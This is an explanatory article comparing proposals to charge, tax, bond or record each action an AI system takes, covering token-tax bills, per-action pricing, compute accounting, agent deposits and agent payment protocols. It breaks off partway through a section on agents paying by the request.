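# Should AI systems carry a cost for each action? Charges, records and accountability for AI use

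## What a cost per action could mean

Tax lawyers, AI safety researchers, designers of agent software and others have proposed attaching a cost to each action an AI system takes. Some want a tax, some want the system to put money at risk before it acts, and some want only a record of what each system used and on whose authority. Many of the proposals are partly meant to help people see what AI systems consume and find someone to answer for what the systems do.

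The proposals are hard to compare because the meanings of "cost" and "action" vary between them. Understanding the differences takes some background on how AI systems work and how people pay for them now.

### How people pay for AI today

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write in tokens. A token is a small piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. A model call is one request to a model and the answer it returns. Training produces the model, and inference is running the trained model to get answers. Both take compute, the processing work that chips do. Engineers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

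An agent is an AI system that takes a series of steps by itself to finish a task, using tools to do things such as search the web, run a program or send a payment. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. Agents use many tokens. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* explains that each step re-sends the whole conversation so far, so a ten-step task makes the model process the same opening material ten times. The tasks can also be very long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that works on engineering problems for days and can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, further agents that take on parts of the job.

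Developers who build on these models pay by the token. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, but only 20 cents per million for input stored from an earlier call. Many models also generate "reasoning" tokens before answering, which OpenAI bills as output although it does not show them as answer text. After each request, the developer gets a count of the tokens used.

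Most consumers see no such count. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists the individual plans as Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million paying subscribers, including business customers, in December 2026. Roughly eleven in twelve users therefore pay nothing, and subscribers pay nothing extra for another question within their plan's limits.

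Some users have no provider to pay because they run the model themselves. They can do this with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. Cloud companies also sell access to open-weight models by the token, but an operator can self-host, which means running the model on hardware it controls. There is then no outside seller of model calls, and so no invoice on which to count tokens or add a tax. The operator still has to pay for chips and electricity, and Slesinsky (2023), in *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*, a letter to the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that running a model on one's own computer has an opportunity cost because it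 keeps the machine busy.

### One job, several counts

Suppose a company's agent has to find the cheapest supplier of office chairs and place an order. It makes 200 model calls, and in 120 of them it uses a tool, such as a web search or a supplier's order form. It uses 2 million tokens, which cost $10 at a flat $5 per million. The chips use 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, about as much as a small electric heater uses in an hour. These figures are illustrative.

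A flat price of $10 is a simplification, but a plausible one. At Anthropic's rates for Fable 5.2, a job with 200,000 tokens of output, 200,000 of new input and 1.6 million of stored input would cost $9.92. If the operator paid the full input price for the stored input too, the job would cost $22.40.

The number of actions the agent has taken depends on what counts as one action, so a fixed charge of one cent per action gives very different totals under different definitions.

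| Unit of action | Number in the job | Share of the $10 bill per unit | Total charge at one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2,000,000 | $0.000005 | $20,000 |
| Model call | 200 | $0.05 | $2.00 |
| Tool use | 120 | about $0.08 | $1.20 |
| Completed transaction | 1 | $10.00 | $0.01 |

"A small charge for each action" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the unit. A cent per token, for example, would be absurdly high. Operators can also reduce the number of some units more easily than others. If an agent buying chairs for a company combines 200 calls into 100 longer ones, the total under a per-call charge falls by half, though the company gets the same chairs.

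Companies that sell AI agents have already had to choose which unit to charge for. Salesforce, a business-software company, at first charged $2 for each conversation with one of its Agentforce agents, however simple or complex the question. It then began to sell "actions" at 10 cents each, defining an action as a function the agent runs on Salesforce's platform to get information or perform a task. In Salesforce's own example, a customer asks how two products differ, and the agent answers and sets up a meeting with a sales representative. This would cost $2 as one conversation, but 30 to 60 cents as three to six actions.

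The company has since added more units. Customers buy credits, which cost $500 per 100,000 when the scheme began, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* (2025). Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists a basic prompt at 2 credits, a standard action at 20 and a "resolution" by the company's help agent at 400. At the original price, these cost 1 cent, 10 cents and $2.

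Engineers who want records rather than revenue define an action differently. Under Salesforce's action pricing, an exchange in which the agent executes no function is free. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that deal with one another across organisations, treats every message an agent exchanges as an action, along with each tool use, payment and handover of work to another agent.

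None of these units measures the consequences of an agent's actions. Most of the chair job is harmless searching and comparing. If the agent orders ten times too many chairs, the damage comes from one step out of 200, and that step may use no more tokens than the others.

### Four meanings of "cost"

In the plainest sense, the cost is money that rises with use. The chair-buying company already pays its model provider a $10 usage charge. A token tax would add a payment to the government. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) suggests taxing a percentage of the provider's token bill. At the 10 percent rate in the paper's worked example, the tax on the chair job would be $1, if the tax applied. The proposal covers only final consumption, so some business use would be exempt. The provider would owe the tax, though it may well pass it on to the customer. Someone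 would have to record how many tokens went to a customer, in which country and at what price, but not what the agent did with them.

A cost can also take the form of a calculation. With proof of work, a server responds to a request by sending a puzzle. The requesting computer must find a number that, when joined to a given string of characters and run through a scrambling function, produces a result starting with several zeros. It has to try one number after another, while the server can check the answer in a single step. The calculation uses the requester's electricity and delays the request, but the server's owner receives no money. The server only has to record a valid solution, which contains no information about whose computer found it.

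A deposit works differently. The operator puts up money before the agent acts, gets it back if the agent behaves well, and forfeits it if the agent misbehaves. Other terms for this in the literature are stake, bond and collateral. Deposits appeal partly because reputation may be a weak restraint on software. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of reputation in markets for agents, argues that reputation restrains an agent less when it can easily return under a new identity and quickly rebuild its standing. A deposit avoids this weakness because the operator has already handed over the money.

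In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing agent economies, an agent that takes on a high-risk task in a $100,000 mission must deposit about $376,000, which it gets back when the task succeeds. An honest operator loses only the interest the money could have earned in the meantime, about $52 a day at 5 percent a year, but it needs to have $376,000 to spare. A forfeited deposit could go to the marketplace that held it, but it compensates for the harm only if it goes to the injured party. The written record must include the deposit, the rule the agent would forfeit it for breaking, and a finding on whether the agent broke that rule.

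A cost can also be recorded without being charged to anyone. Many large companies already log how much computing each of their projects uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for a common standard for such compute accounting, much as common accounting rules let investors compare the finances of different firms. Zou and colleagues would extend this accounting to individual agents, with a usage record that can be traced back through any chain of delegation to an operator. For the chair job, the entry might list 2 million tokens, $10, 1 kilowatt-hour, the agent's identifier and the name of the purchasing department. Nobody owes anything beyond the ordinary bill, although someone has to pay for keeping the records.

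### Tracing an action and answering for it

Traceability means being able to find out afterwards which system acted, with what resources and for whom. Accountability means that an identified party must explain the action and bear its consequences. An action may be traceable without anyone being accountable for it.

Imagine that a company's agent pays a forged invoice for $40,000. A complete log records the agent's identifier, the time, the receiving account and the permission the agent acted under. The company blames the model's provider, saying a competent model would have spotted the forgery. The provider replies that the company let an agent send money with no human check. The firm that built the agent's software points to a clause in its contract that makes the customer bear the risk of payments. All three agree on what happened, but they still need a contract, an insurer or a court to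 settle who bears the loss.

Ordinary billing has the opposite gap. Providers usually charge usage to an API key, a code that identifies a customer's account. Zou and colleagues object that this ties costs to the key rather than to the agent that did the work. The provider knows whom to invoice, but if the customer runs fifty agents on one key, the invoice doesn't show which one went wrong.

Some designers write separate rules for liability and records. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) sets conditions under which one agent may delegate a task to another. One condition makes the delegating agent liable for any violation by the agent it chose, and another requires the delegation to be recorded in the delegating agent's audit trail. An agent has no assets to lose unless a person or an organisation has funded it, so making the agent liable only works if its operator has put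 up money or a court can make the operator pay.

### Four purposes, four positions

People who argue for a cost have at least four aims, often several at once. The first is to slow AI down. Slesinsky wants a small tax to discourage people from running models in a loop unattended, while some economists hope to slow the automation of jobs. The second is to raise money, because Irwin and colleagues worry that governments will lose wage-tax revenue as machines take over work. The third is to make AI companies bear the cost of harm to others, or avoid causing it. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that tax incentives could help to limit copyright infringement and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. The fourth is to have a record of AI use, which CSET says companies could use to manage their budgets and outsiders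 could use to study energy use and risk.

Once a charge changes how a company uses AI, it serves some of these purposes better than others. Suppose a token tax leads the company to buy its chairs using half as many tokens. AI activity falls, but the treasury also collects half as much. A supplier harmed by a mistaken order is no better protected, unless the government sets the money aside for such losses. If the company instead avoids the tax by moving the job to a self-hosted model, the job may disappear from the public record, leaving that record less complete than it would have been without the tax.

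The writers fall into roughly four camps. Slesinsky and Irwin and colleagues want a public charge on each call or token. *AgentCity* and similar designs have agents pay for what they use and put up deposits, under marketplace rules rather than tax law. Zou and colleagues and CSET offer ways to record use without charging for it. The last camp would charge for something else or for nothing. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* prefers caps and a progressive tax on the compute that AI companies put into their own research, while Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, rejects a tax on computing outright.

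## The case for a public charge on each call or token

Slesinsky's letter dates from April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. Hobbyists had just begun to run such models in loops, where each answer becomes the next instruction without anyone typing. Slesinsky proposed a small tax on each model call and compared it to a Tobin tax, the tiny levy on every currency trade that the economist James Tobin suggested to governments in the 1970s. An importer who changes money once to pay for a shipment would hardly notice the levy, but a speculator who trades the same currency all day would pay it every time and might find the trades no longer worth making.

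A tax on model calls would fall on loops in the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot five questions would pay the tax five times, while someone running a program that calls a model every five seconds through an eight-hour night would pay it 5,760 times, even if the program has no task and is only letting the model "think".

Slesinsky cared about loops because they take away the user's time to react. In an ordinary chat, the model does nothing between messages, so the user can take as long as they like to decide what to do next, or close the window. A model running by itself has no such pauses. Slesinsky thought this was "much more dangerous" than chat, though not yet as dangerous as experimenting with computer viruses.

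Slesinsky also proposed a minimum reaction time. He feared that models answering one another at high speed in a market or an online forum could set off something like a flash crash, the sudden collapse in prices that can happen when automated traders react to each other. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading so that people can work out what is going on. Slesinsky would have built a delay into the interface through which programs send their calls, so that it covered every kind of use. A person chatting would barely notice a two-second minimum, but the 200 calls of the chair job would take at least 6 minutes 40 seconds if the agent made them one after another.

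He did not think the tax was necessary yet, because a GPT-4 call cost several cents and that was enough to discourage use. But he expected costs to drop and knew that tax laws take time to make. He did not think either limit would make AI safe, but he preferred both to attempts to stop AI from getting smarter, because researchers have no agreed measure of machine intelligence that a regulator could use.

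### What a charge per call would encourage

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a reply on his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz described the tax on calls as "pretty terrible tax policy". Many of his objections concern enforcement, such as how anyone would collect the tax from people running models on their own machines. But he also thought the tax would give people the wrong incentives even if everyone paid it.

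A fixed tax per call ignores length, so users would save money by making fewer, larger calls. It would also favour stronger models, which can do more with each call. Suppose, using invented prices, that an operator can do a task with either 1,000 calls to a small model at a fifth of a cent each or 50 calls to a large model at 8 cents each. Without a tax, the small model is cheaper, at $2 against $4. A tax of one cent per call would raise the totals to $12 and $4.50, and the operator would switch to the large model. A 10 percent tax would instead raise them to $2.20 and $4.40, and the operator would keep using the small model.

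Mowshowitz considers this the worst possible result, because he thinks the danger lies mainly in training ever more powerful models. Readers who share Slesinsky's worry about unattended loops may mind the switch less, but the tax would do little about those loops either. Mowshowitz predicted that companies would avoid the tax by moving the loop inside the call. Something similar has since happened for reasons unrelated to tax, and a single request can now produce thousands of reasoning tokens. A call tax would charge such a request the same amount as one that produces a one-word reply.

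Operators couldn't merge every call. An agent that needs a supplier's price before deciding whether to keep searching usually has to wait for the result and then send another call. So the tax would be highest for agents that often stop to check the results of their actions, and discouraging those checks seems counterproductive for a safety measure.

Mowshowitz also thought that a small tax would hardly slow anything. He argued that model calls are rarely the main cost of running an autonomous agent, and that a rate high enough to deter people would be prohibitive. Because compute keeps getting cheaper, a tax would cause a short delay at best unless it made up most of the cost of use.

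The comparison with Tobin's tax helps to show when he is right. A currency speculator may earn a tiny fraction of a percent on each trade, so a tiny tax can wipe out the gain. Some uses of AI, perhaps including mass-produced spam, have margins that thin. But if the agent saves the company $300 on office chairs, a total tax of $2 on its 200 calls gives nobody a reason to stop it.

Mowshowitz agreed that people should worry about machines that act faster than humans can follow, though he said that this point had "already come and gone". He again objected to the incentives, this time those created by a minimum delay. The delay would affect users of larger models least, because those models are generally slower, and it would encourage operators to do more in each step.

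He preferred that governments tax the training of large models. If they also wanted to tax use, perhaps because workers pay tax and computers don't, he thought the tax should be proportional to compute, so that nobody would gain by making calls longer.

### A share of the token bill

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax of roughly this proportional kind, but on the price of tokens and for a different reason. They define a token tax as a usage-based surcharge on inference at the point of sale. In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that researchers should make studying the tax a priority, and they acknowledge that several parts of it don't work yet.

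They are worried about public finances and say little about runaway software. They place the token tax among what economists call robot taxes, which are meant to tax automated work about as heavily as human work. Governments tend to tax wages more than capital to encourage investment. Once capital does the work, that policy gives employers a reason to prefer machines, and the treasury loses revenue as wages shrink.

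To show how short, they borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen purely for illustration, the ceiling is about 46 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income, 18 percent when it receives 80 percent, and about 5 percent when it receives 95 percent. No tax rate on wages can raise more than the ceiling, so the government has to tax something else. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption for as long as humans remain the main consumers.

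The cloud companies that run models for AI developers would do much of the administration. They would collect the count of billed tokens, check it through a series of audits, work out the tax and report it to the government, and the developer would then pay. Irwin and colleagues give cloud companies this job because developers have an obvious motive to report too few tokens, and because cloud companies already log how much compute each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. Some companies, such as Google, both develop models and run the data centres. Irwin and colleagues would give these companies the same duties, so they would be checking their own token counts.

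Only AI companies with revenue above some threshold would pay the tax, to protect small domestic firms. Irwin and colleagues also suggest delaying the tax until AI profits reach "transformative levels". But they want governments to pass the law early, while governments still depend on their citizens' work and have a reason to look after them. Governments could do both by passing a law that takes effect only when profits reach that level.

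Supporters of a token tax emphasize that it captures value where people use AI, wherever the model runs. Suppose someone in Greece buys $100 of tokens for personal use from an American company. The company can book its profit in a low-tax country, so Greece may get nothing from a tax on profits. A 10 percent token tax would give Greece $10. This is an advantage over corporation tax, especially for countries with no large AI companies of their own. The advantage over value-added tax is smaller, because many countries already charge that tax where the customer is. One of the experts interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* would simply extend value-added tax to the digital services it doesn't yet cover. Lockwood, interviewed for the same article, was open to a token tax. A token tax is also based on spending rather than value,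 so it would still be $10 if the Greek customer used the tokens to write a bestseller.

The exemption for business use is harder to defend, because it leaves companies with a tax incentive to choose AI workers over human ones, which Irwin and colleagues say a robot tax should remove. They want to tax only final consumption, and a company that replaces a bookkeeper with an agent is buying tokens as a business input. Their own example of an untaxed product is a chatbot that one business sells to another. The company would therefore pay payroll tax on the bookkeeper but no token tax on the agent, while a pensioner who buys tokens for personal use would pay the token tax.

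Exempting inputs may be sensible if the tax is meant to raise money, because a tax on inputs pushes companies towards wasteful methods of production and piles up as goods pass from one company to the next. But a tax that employers don't pay can't change their choice between people and machines. Irwin and colleagues don't seem to have settled whether they want the tax to raise money or to change that choice. Elsewhere in the paper, they count any company that runs an open-weight model in-house to avoid buying model calls as a tax evader, which only makes sense if the company would have owed tax on those calls.

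Most consumers use a free service or a flat subscription, so they have no token bill to which a 10 percent tax could apply. To tax final consumption, a government would have to tax the subscription, as an ordinary sales tax does, or estimate the market price of the tokens used.

Some politicians would do the opposite and tax business use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, wants a token tax on commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships.

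### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

On 6 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a token tax bill in the US House of Representatives with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The official record of H.R. 10044, the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), gives the bill's first purpose as "to impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage".

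According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, the tax would apply to certain companies that develop large foundation models, sell access to them or modify them. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. For open-weight models, the company that deploys the model may owe the tax, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office.

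H.R. 10044 treats sales to businesses like any other sales, so the provider of the chair company's model would owe tax on the job, but it would probably be exempt under Irwin and colleagues' plan.

Under the bill, a company would pay the larger of two amounts each year. One is a percentage of the fair market value of the tokens it processed. The other is a percentage of its revenue from AI services plus certain dealings with related companies, which are presumably included to stop a company from selling cheaply to its own subsidiary. The rates start at 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue, and both rise with unemployment. The starting rates apply while U-4, an official unemployment rate that also counts people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5 percent.

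The token calculation gives 2% of the tokens' market value, and the revenue calculation gives 3% of revenue. The token calculation therefore gives the larger sum only if the tokens' market value is more than 1.5 times the revenue.

In an ordinary sale at the market price, T and R are the same number. On the chair job the two calculations give 20 cents and 30 cents, so the company owes 30 cents, which it can work out without counting tokens. For any company that mostly sells its tokens at the market price, the "token tax" at its starting rates is a 3 percent tax on revenue. This is close to a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Amodei has floated a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, while acknowledging that it was against his own economic interest.

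The token calculation starts to matter when a company gives many tokens away. If a company earns $1 billion from sales at market prices, it would need to process a further $500 million worth of unpaid tokens before the token calculation applied. ChatGPT has many free users and might conceivably reach that level. That depends on which tokens count, and the two descriptions of the bill differ. PRIA refers to tokens "processed", which would seem to include free use and perhaps a developer's own research. Casar's office refers to the tokens that companies "sell". On that wording, the token calculation would apply only to companies that sell at less than two-thirds of the market price.

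Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, that the rule would stop companies from gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token. It probably would, mainly because the definition rarely affects the tax owed. If a provider makes each token twice as long and charges twice as much for it, its revenue and the total market value of its tokens stay the same.

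H.R. 10044 would start collecting at a low rate and raise the rate if jobs disappear, which solves a problem that Irwin and colleagues handle with a dormant law. But U-4, the unemployment measure that sets the rate, rises in any recession. If a banking crisis put millions out of work, the rate on AI companies would go up just as their customers were cutting back, unless the Treasury used its power to suspend the tax in an extraordinary emergency. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in the press release that the tax will raise little revenue if AI doesn't replace millions of workers. That is true only if AI sales stay small, because the industry would owe 3 percent of its revenue even if it destroyed no jobs.

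All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, named after the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and charities to hire people for work such as child care and housing construction. The jobs would have to be full-time and include health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

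The House referred the bill to two committees, Education and Workforce and Ways and Means. PRIA's page shows no recorded votes and a fourth sponsor, Ro Khanna, who joined on 20 August. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Republican support is doubtful. In June, Roll Call quoted Senator Mike Rounds as saying that a tax on AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere, although Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". Taxing AI has some momentum among Democrats. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a Senate bill from September that would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits.

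### Fixed charges, percentages and falling prices

The best-known proposal for a fixed charge on tokens comes from Mark Cuban, an American investor and television personality. According to Digital Today, Cuban suggested in May 2026 that the federal government tax commercial AI providers at less than 50 cents per million tokens. Open-source models and models running on personal devices would be exempt.

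The table applies each charge to the chair job, first at $5 per million tokens and then on a cheap model at 25 cents. Slesinsky named no rate, so one cent per call is only an example. The 10 percent rate comes from the worked example by Irwin and colleagues, but the table does not apply their exemption for business use.

| Charge | Job with a $10 bill | Same job with a 50-cent bill |
|---|---|---|
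| One cent per call | $2.00 (20%) | $2.00 (400%) |
| Cuban's ceiling, 50 cents per million tokens | $1.00 (10%) | $1.00 (200%) |
| 10 percent of the token bill | $1.00 (10%) | $0.05 (10%) |
| H.R. 10044, 3 percent of revenue | $0.30 (3%) | $0.015 (3%) |
| H.R. 10044, 2 percent of token value | $0.20 (2%) | $0.01 (2%) |

At $5 per million tokens, Cuban's ceiling and the 10 percent tax are the same amount. On the cheap model, Cuban's tax is twice the price, while the 10 percent tax is five cents. Mowshowitz complained about this in 2023, asking why anyone would want to tax some uses at more than 100 percent and others at almost nothing.

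The charge as a percentage of price varies just as widely within a single model. At Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Cuban's ceiling would add 1.25 percent to the price of output and 250 percent to the price of stored input. Agents re-send a lot of stored input, so the charge would fall heavily on tokens that cost the provider very little to process.

As AI prices fall, a fixed charge on each call or token becomes a larger share of what users pay. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, a far more capable model. At the top of the market, input prices have therefore fallen by about 30 percent a year and output prices by about 10 percent. The price of a given level of ability has fallen faster, because much cheaper models can now do what GPT-4 could do in 2023.

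If a government charged Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens when tokens cost $5 per million, the tax would be 10 percent of the price. If prices then fell by 30 percent a year, the same charge would be 29 percent of the price after three years and 60 percent after five. If prices halved every year, it would be 80 percent after three years and 320 percent after five. A legislature could keep adjusting the rate, but legislatures are slow to do this. Congress last raised the federal petrol tax, a fixed 18.4 cents a gallon, in 1993.

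A percentage charge shrinks in dollars as the price falls. If the price of the chair job falls from $10 to 50 cents, a 10 percent tax raises 5 cents instead of $1, and people would have to run twenty times as many jobs to produce the same revenue. The smaller charge is a serious drawback for Slesinsky's purpose. He wanted the tax for a time when model calls became so cheap that price no longer discouraged anyone from leaving a loop running, and a percentage of that price would not discourage anyone either. A fixed charge would still discourage some use, but whether it discouraged too much would depend on how well the government had predicted the price.

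Irwin and colleagues get this point wrong when they defend the token tax against a tax on FLOPs. They imagine a developer that finds a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation. A FLOP tax would fall by half even though the tokens replace as much human work as before, while the token tax, they say, would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge like Cuban's, but they propose a percentage of the bill, so their tax would also fall by half if the developer passed on its savings by halving the price.

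The amount due under a fixed charge per token also depends heavily on what counts as a token. Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the same passage can make many more tokens in one language than in another. David Friedman raised this in a reply to Cuban, summarised in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Mandarin text takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many. A flat tax per token would therefore charge companies and speakers different amounts for the same content. Friedman also objected that the tax would be the same on a million tokens of spam as on a million tokens of expert legal analysis.

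A percentage tax solves part of this problem. If a company splits the same text into twice as many tokens and halves the price per token, it owes the same tax. But speakers of languages that need more tokens already pay more at the same price per token, and a percentage tax raises their bills further. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages. They worry less about differences between tokenizers, because they expect the tax to encourage companies to split text more efficiently.

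Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Said He Was 'Crucified' For Backing Crypto Regulation* lists better incentives for tokenization among Cuban's aims for his tax. A company that fits the same text into half as many tokens would pay half as much tax. Some of that saving would reflect real efficiency, since a model that processes fewer tokens generally does less computation, but some could come from relabelling the same computation as fewer tokens, which Casar set out to prevent.

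### What the supporters hope to achieve

Apart from efficiency, Cuban mainly wants the tax to raise money for the federal debt. TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* gives his estimate as $10 billion a year. At the full 50 cents per million tokens, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, or 10 billion jobs the size of the chair order. He also hoped the tax would make large operators manage their energy use better, and none of these aims depends on AI putting anyone out of work.

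Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, recommends taxing both robots and AI tokens. In an August 2026 essay that Fortune (2026) quotes, he points out that an employer who hires a person pays payroll tax, while an employer who buys a robot can usually write off the cost at once as a business expense. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," he writes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the taxes are meant to make it more expensive to replace people and to raise money for those who still lose their work. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates says he has in mind a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with taxing robots and tokens, though Fortune (2026) reports that he is "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more.

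Gates's two purposes call for very different rates. Zak Kidd, an entrepreneur, wants states to "tax the task" by charging for each activity a robot performs. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he gives the example of a hotel that replaces a housekeeper who costs $28 an hour with a robot that costs $2 an hour. If the $28 is all wages, the American employer's share of payroll tax, at 7.65 percent, is about $2.14 an hour. A tax that replaced only that revenue would have to exceed 100 percent of the robot's cost. A tax that made the robot as expensive as the housekeeper would have to be $26 an hour plus the $2.14 in payroll tax that the hotel no longer pays.

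The example concerns robots, but the same arithmetic applies to any machine that is much cheaper than the person it replaces. The 2 or 3 percent tax in H.R. 10044 would hardly affect an employer's decision when the gap is that large. Neither would the 10 percent that DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, said his search company was willing to pay, according to Osmonbekov. Taxes at these rates can raise money if people use a great deal of AI, but they could change the decision only where the machine and the worker cost nearly the same. Casar's office nonetheless says that the bill would save jobs by "helping to cancel out" the tax break for automation, though it would do so by only two or three cents on the dollar.

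Casar's stronger argument is that the tax would bring in more money when more people need help. Many economists think that taxing something businesses use in production is less efficient than taxing their profits. When the Times put this to him, he replied that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas AI sales should grow as unemployment grows. He wants to spend the proceeds on jobs because he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic" and thinks retraining won't be enough by itself in the face of mass unemployment, comparing it to "swimming lessons on the Titanic". But Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, expect a specific tax on AI to do "far less than its supporters hope".

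Cuban, Gates, Casar and Slesinsky do not give traceability as a reason for their taxes. Slesinsky wanted fewer unattended loops, and a tax can discourage a loop without anyone knowing who is running it. In the debate over Cuban's plan, tracking comes up as an objection. Cryptonewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* reports his opponents' warning that the tax would expand government tracking.

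Irwin and colleagues come closest. They would have cloud companies keep token-level usage data so that tax authorities could compare it with what AI developers report and catch those who underpay. H.R. 10044 needs even less detail. An AI company would owe tax once a year on its total sales, which would include the 30 cents from the chair job without listing it separately. The bill does include $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but that money is for research on how AI affects pay, hours and job losses.

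Mowshowitz is the writer in this debate who connects taxes with tracking. He lists keeping AI activity "legible and within human control" among the possible reasons for an AI tax. But he thought a tracking regime would come from a tax on the chips themselves.

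## The case for agents that pay for what they use and put up a deposit

An AI company pays a token tax to a government, and the agent that used the tokens is not involved. Other writers would give the agent its own wallet, so that it could buy model calls and data, sell services to other agents, and have money at stake when it took on a job. They hope that markets could then provide some of the supervision, because badly behaved agents would lose money, customers or the right to trade.

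### Markets built for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the broadest version of this case in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can follow. They think this will happen inside the ordinary economy unless someone plans otherwise, and that a failure among agents could then spread to everybody else. They cite the 2010 stock market flash crash as a warning.

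They propose "sandbox economies", which are linked digital markets where agents deal with one another behind a partial barrier. The barrier might be a separate currency that operators could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. In one of their examples, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. The assistant whose user cares less gives way in return for a payment from the other, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its own user.

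Tomašev and colleagues rely on reputation and exclusion more than on deposits. Each agent would carry credentials, which are digital certificates that an issuer signs so that anyone can detect tampering. For example, a marketplace could certify that an agent had completed its past sales, and a buyer who trusts the marketplace could check the signature. Regulators could revoke the certificates of agents that break the rules, or even outlaw deals with unregistered agents. Other AI systems, called oversight agents, would monitor the trading because there would be too much for people to follow. Tomašev and colleagues add that oversight agents can't do this without a wider legal framework.

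Expelling an agent punishes its operator only if the operator can't register a new one. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which one person creates many fake identities to claim more than a fair share of a resource. They suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. That may work for personal assistants, but a company can have good reasons to run a thousand agents.

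### Paying by the request

Agents can already pay for things without a sandbox. Since 1997, the web's technical standard has included the reply code 402, "Payment Required". It went almost unused for decades because there was no cheap way to pay a few cents. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a payment system that uses the code.

Suppose the chair-buying agent wants a supplier's price list that costs 2 cents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents on blockchains, describes the payment steps. The agent sends an ordinary web request, and the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms, such as the price and the address to pay. The agent then repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation to transfer 2 cents, usually in USDC, a digital coin meant to be worth one dollar. A third party called a facilitator checks the signature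 and makes the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The server then sends the price list.

FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial technology site, points out that the agent needs no account with the supplier, no API key and no human approval. It adds that the fee on a 3-cent card payment could exceed the payment, while a USDC transfer on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, costs less than a cent. If a provider sold model calls this way, the chair job would involve 200 payments averaging 5 cents each.

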